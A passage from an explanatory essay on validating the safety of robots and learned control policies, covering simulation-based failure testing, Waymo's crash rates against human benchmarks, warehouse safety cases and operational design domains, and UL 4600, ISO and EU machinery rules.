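which is the correct answer. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need more than 500,000 trips for the same precision.

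The method can underestimate risk if the engineer overlooks a danger. Suppose the robot also hits a glass door on one in 2,000 ordinary trips. The true collision rate is then six in 10,000. The method simulates only about 500 ordinary trips, so there is a 78% chance that none of them includes a door collision. The engineer would then report one in 10,000, a sixth of the true rate, with a narrow margin of error.

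Adaptive stress testing uses an algorithm to search for failures. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for an aircraft collision avoidance system. The algorithm controls disturbances, such as sensor noise and the movements of other aircraft, and is rewarded for causing a failure through events that are as likely as possible. The method produces plausible accidents for engineers to study but doesn't estimate how often they occur.

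Learned adversarial traffic can reduce the number of trials needed to estimate a crash rate. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most likely to cause a crash. The simulated drivers learned only from these critical moments. Importance weights then converted the resulting crashes into an estimate of the crash rate in normal traffic. Feng and colleagues report that this makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

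The simulator's errors affect all three methods. If real pedestrians step out five times as often as simulated ones, the corridor estimate is five times too low, however many trips the engineer simulates. A search may also find an accident that depends on a quirk of the physics engine. None of the methods can find a failure that the simulator doesn't model, such as a battery fire.

### The crash record of a driverless fleet

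One kind of robot, the robotaxi, has now driven enough real miles for its harm to be estimated directly. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a regularly updated data page, compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The crash counts below are calculated from the reductions in crash rates published there. The last column applies an exact 95% interval to those counts and treats the human rate as known.

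| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo crashes / expected at human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 / 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 / 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 / 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The most serious outcome has the fewest events and the widest interval. In individual cities, there can be too few events to support a conclusion. Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, a 100% reduction from the human rate. Human drivers would have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would still have a 15% chance of having none.

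Deaths are rarer still. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers in the same places were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. Zero fatal crashes over Waymo's distance was therefore compatible with a true rate almost three times the human one. Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, so it groups them with serious injuries.

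The human benchmark is harder to establish than the arithmetic. Drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported, while companies must report every known injury crash involving a driverless car, so Waymo raises the human injury crash rate to account for missing reports. Without this adjustment, its calculated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

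Teoh and colleagues instead read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% qualified or might have qualified, including 64 crashes that involved driverless Waymo cars. On this basis, Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.40. For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), based on 14 crashes. The judgments were subjective, but the results broadly agree with Waymo's own figures, which makes it less likely that either result is an artifact of its method.

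The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the evidence but quotes a concession that the analysis would be "more credible if it didn't come from Waymo". The IIHS study partly addresses that objection, but its mileage data still comes from Waymo.

Location also affects comparisons with human drivers. The IIHS study found a reduction in all police-reportable crashes of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog SF's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests the difference may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. Within a city, some streets are much more dangerous than others. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, describe a driverless service in San Francisco that expanded into denser areas.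 The human crash rate where it drove was then more than 30% above the county's average, so a comparison with that average would have been unfair to the service. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day.

Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study had nobody inside, which complicates the injury figures because there were fewer people to injure. Waymo responds that its figures include injuries to everyone involved and that crashes with airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, fell by a similar amount.

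Critics also dispute whether the average driver is the right comparison, since that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two stricter standards. Besides the average driver, Waymo compares its cars with a model of a driver who is always attentive and unimpaired. Phil Koopman, a researcher on self-driving car safety, prefers a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the situation. Applying Koopman's standard to a crash near a school in Santa Monica means asking whether the car was driving cautiously enough for a chaotic drop-off, not how fast it reacted. Nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover or how often they crash, so researchers can't easily turn either standard into a crash rate.

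Similar estimates aren't possible for most other fleets. American rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) criticises the federal data system for this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and covers every company that files reports. This method can show that relatively few of a fleet's crashes happen at junctions, but not how often the fleet crashes, because a fleet that crashed ten times as often in every category would have the same mix.

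Even Waymo's record combines all the company's driverless miles across many versions of the software and hardware, so it doesn't describe one fixed policy. Waymo explains that dividing the miles by version would weaken the statistics, which is plainly true with only three serious crashes. A new release starts with no miles of its own, so the company has to judge its safety before it has enough crash data on that release.

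## What a robot safety claim has to state

A company approving a robot that has no accident record yet needs to write down exactly what it believes about the robot's safety and why. Safety engineers have a standard form for this. They name the system, its use and its operating conditions, then state the maximum rate at which it causes harm of a given severity, how confident they are in the claim, and what evidence they have. If any of these parts is missing, it is hard to say what would prove the claim wrong.

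### A warehouse claim beside a benchmark result

Suppose a company wants to use a learned navigation policy to drive carts in its warehouse. A laser scanner connected directly to the brakes stops a cart when it gets too close to a person, whatever the policy does. The table compares an invented claim about these carts with a typical result on PointGoal1, the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot.

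| Part | Warehouse claim | "Average cost below 25 on PointGoal1" |
|---|---|---|
| System | Cart model C, policy version 3.1, scanner and brakes | One trained policy, or several from the same algorithm |
| Use | Carrying boxes from shelves to packing tables | Driving to a series of targets |
| Conditions | Dry, level floor, trained staff, loads up to 60 kg | Random layouts from one generator, accurate sensors |
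| Harm and severity | A collision injury that needs hospital treatment | None; the cost counts steps inside marked circles |
| Rate | At most one per million operating hours | Fewer than 25 steps per 1,000-step episode |
| Confidence | 95% | Often none, or the spread over a few training runs |
| Evidence | Site trials, stop tests, validated simulation | Simulated episodes |

The benchmark result's conditions are more exact than the warehouse claim's because software defines them completely. Anyone can reproduce them, whereas no two days in a warehouse are the same. But the benchmark result is weaker in the harm and rate rows. With 20 carts that each run 5,000 hours a year, the company's target means about one serious collision injury every ten years. Workers can argue about whether that is acceptable, which they couldn't do with the benchmark's 25 steps in a circle.

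A claim can be statistically valid but too loose to be useful. In *CORE-RL*, GS and colleagues calculate a guaranteed minimum for each policy's average return, alongside the limit on its failure rate. On the Point robot's Goal task with slightly noisy motors, PPO averaged a return of about 26, but the guaranteed minimum was −274. A gap that large implies that the formula allowed for returns spanning a range of 20,000.

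### The operational design domain

The conditions in a claim make up the robot's operational design domain. An engineer defines the domain precisely by listing the conditions that matter and giving each a permitted range. The robot is inside its domain, and the claim applies, only while every condition is within its range. Each condition also needs a check that works on site and a response for when the check fails.

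| Condition | Permitted range | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Dry, level concrete | Wheel-slip sensor, reports of spills | Cart slows down and stops |
| Load | Up to 60 kg and 80 cm high | Scale and height bar at the loading point | Cart doesn't start |
| People | Trained staff only | Locked doors | Carts stop when a visitor enters |
| Scanner | Within 3 cm of the true distance to fixed markers | Test at every charge | Cart stays at the charger |

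The checks matter because a small amount of time outside the domain can account for most of the risk. Suppose the carts cause one serious injury per million hours on dry floors and one per 1,000 hours on wet floors, and the floor is wet 1% of the time. The overall rate is then about 11 per million hours. If the carts detect a wet floor and stop in 95% of cases, the rate drops to about 1.5 per million hours, which still exceeds the target.

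GS and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the set of noise levels at which a policy passes their test. For TRPO-Lagrangian on the Point robot's Goal task, that set includes actuator noise of 0.10 with accurate sensors, but not noise of 0.10 in both the actuators and the sensors. A warehouse manager can't tell by looking at a cart whether its sensor noise is 0.10, so someone has to translate the number into a check such as the one with fixed markers. GS and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test what these domains imply in a real deployment.

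Robot standards limit their scope in the same way. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the current edition of ISO 3691-4, covers driverless trucks, including autonomous mobile robots. It excludes trucks meant for public zones, the extra hazards of work in freezers, and dangerous loads such as molten metal. Even if the warehouse cart fully met this standard, that would not show it is safe in a hospital corridor open to visitors.

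A narrow domain makes a claim easier to support but less useful. If the company fenced people out of the aisles, collisions with them would nearly disappear, but staff could no longer pick goods from the same shelves as the carts.

### Building the safety case

A single test rarely supports every part of a claim, so engineers assemble evidence into a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

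The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the warehouse, it could be that a cart hits someone only if the policy drives at a person and the protective stop then fails. If the policy drives at a person at most once in 1,000 hours, and the stop fails at most once in 1,000 attempts, the limit is again one collision in a million hours, provided the two events are independent. Serious injuries can't be more frequent than collisions, so the same limit applies to them.

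If each limit holds with 95% confidence, the company can be only 90% confident that both hold. To reach 95% confidence in both, it can test each limit at 97.5%, which takes about 3,700 hours and 3,700 stop tests without a failure, instead of 3,000 of each.

A good safety case also records the doubts that could defeat it, which engineers call defeaters.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
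| The policy needs the stop at most once in 1,000 hours | 3,700 supervised hours on site without such an event | Staff kept out of the carts' way during the trial |
| The stop fails at most once in 1,000 attempts | 3,700 successful tests with a dummy, at full speed and load | The dummy reflects the laser better than dark clothes do |
| The policy and the stop fail independently | Separate sensors, tests with dust on both | One loose power cable disables both |
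| The carts stay inside their domain | Records of the door, load and scanner checks | Staff prop the door open on hot days |

The company can answer a doubt with more evidence or with a weaker claim. For example, it could repeat the stop tests with a dummy in black clothes, or require reflective vests and add them to the operational design domain. The hazard analysis also identifies hazards other than collisions, such as falling boxes and battery fires, and the safety case needs separate claims for these.

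A simulated violation count can support part of the first row. The company would need a validated simulation of this warehouse, and the software would have to count one event each time a cart needs the protective stop. If it records one event in 10,000 simulated hours, the rate in the simulation is below one in about 1,800 hours at 97.5% confidence, which is well within the limit.

Now suppose the first 500 hours on site produce two such events. If the simulated rate were right, the chance of seeing two or more would be only about 1 in 800. The company should conclude that the simulation is missing something about the site, and it can no longer rely on the 10,000 hours.

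The count doesn't support the other three rows. It doesn't test the brakes, reveal the loose cable or show whether anyone props the door open. A score on PointGoal1 doesn't fit into any row, because the Point robot isn't a model of the cart. The score could help explain why the engineers chose one training algorithm over another.

### UL 4600

UL 4600 is the best-known standard for safety cases for autonomous machines. Its current edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. It gives developers long lists of topics to consider, called prompts, but doesn't set an acceptable injury rate. Its requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, and design teams are expected to add to the lists.

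The standard applies to an "item" instead of a product, because safety can depend on infrastructure, support services and maintenance as well as the vehicle. In the warehouse, the item would include the server that sends the carts their maps and the person who cleans the scanners. A benchmark result for a policy leaves all of this out.

The first edition of UL 4600, *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), used light road vehicles as its example, with no specific attempt to provide extensive prompts for other machines. UL lists mining, agriculture and light drones among its other applications, and expects later product standards to adapt it to specialised uses. A warehouse company would therefore get useful questions from it, but would have to work out many of the details itself.

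The UL 4600 committee met in April to discuss proposals that included an annex with an example safety case, according to a meeting notice from the American consumer safety regulator (CPSC, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The example would help newcomers, but they might copy its numbers without asking where they came from, as researchers did with the cost limit of 25.

### Duties of manufacturers, integrators and users

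Robot standards divide the safety claim among several parties because no single party knows enough to make all of it. For industrial robot arms, the current standard is the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), treats the robot as an incomplete machine, since how dangerous an arm is depends on its tool, task and workplace. The second part covers the integrator, the company that builds the robot into an application, and The Robot Report notes that this part emphasizes risk assessment. A trained policy is even less complete than an arm because it has no body.

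The American R15.08 series makes a similar division for industrial mobile robots, as ANSI explains. Part 1 requires the manufacturer to document a "specified operating environment" and design a robot with acceptable risk in it. Part 2 covers adapting robots to a particular application and site. Part 3, A3's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (April 2026), covers the user, who has to manage changes to the application and to the "current operating environment".

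A difference between the specified environment and the current one is a practical example of distribution shift. The series assumes that the people who interact with the robots have had training. If the warehouse hires untrained temporary staff in December, the carts are operating outside the manufacturer's specified conditions, even though the carts themselves haven't changed. The manufacturer can't know about this, so the user has to watch for it.

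ISO 3691-4 adds physical tests for driverless trucks, including tests of stability and person detection. It also has an annex on preparing the area where the trucks will work. According to Pilz's *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023), the standard sets required performance levels for safety functions such as braking and detecting people. A draft revision, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2026), was open for comment until September.

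These documents describe machines better than they describe learned behaviour. A3, the American robotics association, reaffirmed Part 1 of R15.08 in 2026 without technical changes to the 2020 text, so that part contains nothing new about learned controllers.

### European rules for learned controllers

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. Like ISO 12100, it requires manufacturers to start their risk assessment from the limits of the machine. It defines risk by both how likely an injury is and how serious it would be.

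An autonomous mobile machine has to work in an enclosed, protected zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. If a remote supervisor is relevant to safety, the machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. The machine also has to perform its safety functions by itself, so the warehouse company couldn't rely on a person at a screen to press stop in time.

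Further rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and some autonomy. Their control systems must not cause them to act outside their defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct them. If safety software makes decisions in such a machine, the machine must record data about those decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

Safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning also need an assessment by an outside body. If the warehouse carts use a learned policy only to choose their path, and a conventional scanner performs the protective stop, this requirement probably doesn't apply to the policy. It could apply if the company replaced the scanner with a learned camera system that detects people. In that case, *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), from the European Co-ordination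 of Notified Bodies for Machinery, recommends that the outside body assess only the embedded learning system. The manufacturer remains responsible for how that system works with the rest of the machine.

It isn't clear how many learned systems these rules cover. Intertek (2025), a certification company, points out that the regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. The term might cover only systems that keep learning in use, or also those that finish learning before release, as most do.

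A law that took effect in July 2026 moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write these more detailed rules. No harmonised standard under the regulation covers AI yet, so manufacturers have to apply the regulation's general safety requirements directly.

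### What each practice costs and adds

Few research groups will write a full safety case, but they can adopt parts of the approach. The table ranks four practices from least to most demanding.

| Practice | Extra cost | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Logging costs, margins and contacts for each episode | Almost nothing | The worst episodes, near misses and hard contacts |
| Testing under disturbances | Computing time | The conditions in which the policy fails |
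| Paired hardware trials | Weeks of work and a robot | How well simulated results predict real ones |
| Field monitoring | A deployed robot and staff to review reports | Actual injuries, missed hazards and changes on site |

Logging provides the most benefit for the effort. Ten numbers for each of 10,000 episodes take up less than a megabyte, and other researchers can use them to apply their own budgets and severity weights.

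Disturbance tests can require more simulation than training. *CORE-RL* runs 10,000 episodes at each of nine noise settings, which takes up to 90 million time steps per policy, compared with ten million for training. Running 300 episodes per setting would reduce the maximum to 2.7 million. If a policy has no failures in all 300 episodes at one setting, its failure rate there is probably below about 1%. This is precise enough to find conditions that make a policy fail.

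Most of the work in paired trials is preparation. If each of 60 layouts takes two hours to arrange, run on the robot and recreate in the simulator, the set takes 120 hours, or three working weeks. These trials are probably the most useful addition before release for anyone making a claim about a real robot, because the value of all the simulated evidence depends on their result.

Field monitoring measures harm directly, so no other practice can replace it. It comes last because it exposes people to the robot, and the company should allow that only when the earlier evidence is good enough.

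### Retrained policies

Standards and safety cases suit a machine that stays the same, but a learned policy may change every month. Ten carts running 16 hours a day would need more than three weeks to repeat 3,700 hours of site trials after each update. Critics can fairly say that a company would either stop improving its policy or stop repeating the tests.

The company can reduce this problem by relying more on the parts that don't change. Suppose it first shows that the protective stop fails at most once in 10,000 attempts, which takes about 37,000 successful tests, or 26 days on an automatic rig that performs one a minute. The claim can then allow the policy to need the stop once in 100 hours instead of once in 1,000. Checking that takes about 370 hours in which the policy never needs the stop, which ten carts could complete in less than three days after each update.

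The stop tests remain valid only if they cover everything the new policy might do. If the old policy always approached people from the front and the new one reverses towards them, the company needs tests of the rear scanner as well. It should therefore test the stop at every speed and in every direction the cart's hardware allows, including those the current policy never uses.

European Union law deals with updates only in part. It requires the original risk assessment to cover foreseeable hazards from a machine's intended self-evolution. It also has a category, "substantial modification", for changes that the manufacturer didn't plan, that create a new hazard or increase a risk, and that require certain further protective measures. If a warehouse, rather than the manufacturer, retrained the policy and the carts began to brake so hard that they needed a wider base to stay upright, the change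 could count as a substantial modification. Retraining that only made the carts drive closer to people might not, even though the protective stop would have to work more often.

### Small laboratories and research benchmarks

Requiring hardware trials in every paper would shut out many university groups and slow work on algorithms that may be years from use. These are good reasons not to require trials, but logging needs no robot, and any group can word its claims to match its evidence. A group without hardware can report that its policy stayed within a cost budget in simulation and make no claim about people.

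The certification rules in the Machinery Regulation also exempt machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. Research groups can share hardware too, as the seven institutions in the RoboArena project did.

Defenders can add that nobody promised certification. Ray and colleagues describe Safety Gym as a set of environments "for measuring research progress", so it would be unfair to fault it for lacking a safety case. However, they also justify their use of constraints by citing safety standards in engineering and risk management. Those standards require reasons for a limit, so researchers who call a policy safe, and not just within budget, take on part of the responsibility for giving those reasons.

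### Safety cases that became paperwork

The most serious objection comes from the record of safety cases. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the best chance to prevent the accident. It left many hazards open or unclassified. The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as a formality.

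Nancy Leveson, whose hazard analysis method looks for accidents in which no part fails, has argued that the format encourages this. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

Recording doubts helps somewhat because it makes someone responsible for finding flaws in the argument. It works better if that person doesn't report to the manager who wants to release the robot. A reviewer could visit the warehouse on a hot day and check whether the door is open.

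A company can also use field data to check its safety case. If the case allows one protective stop for a person in 1,000 hours and the carts record five in the first 1,000, the company has to explain the difference or withdraw the claim. Decades of maintenance records and incident reports did not prevent the errors in the Nimrod safety case, so someone also has to compare the data with the claim and have the authority to stop the carts.
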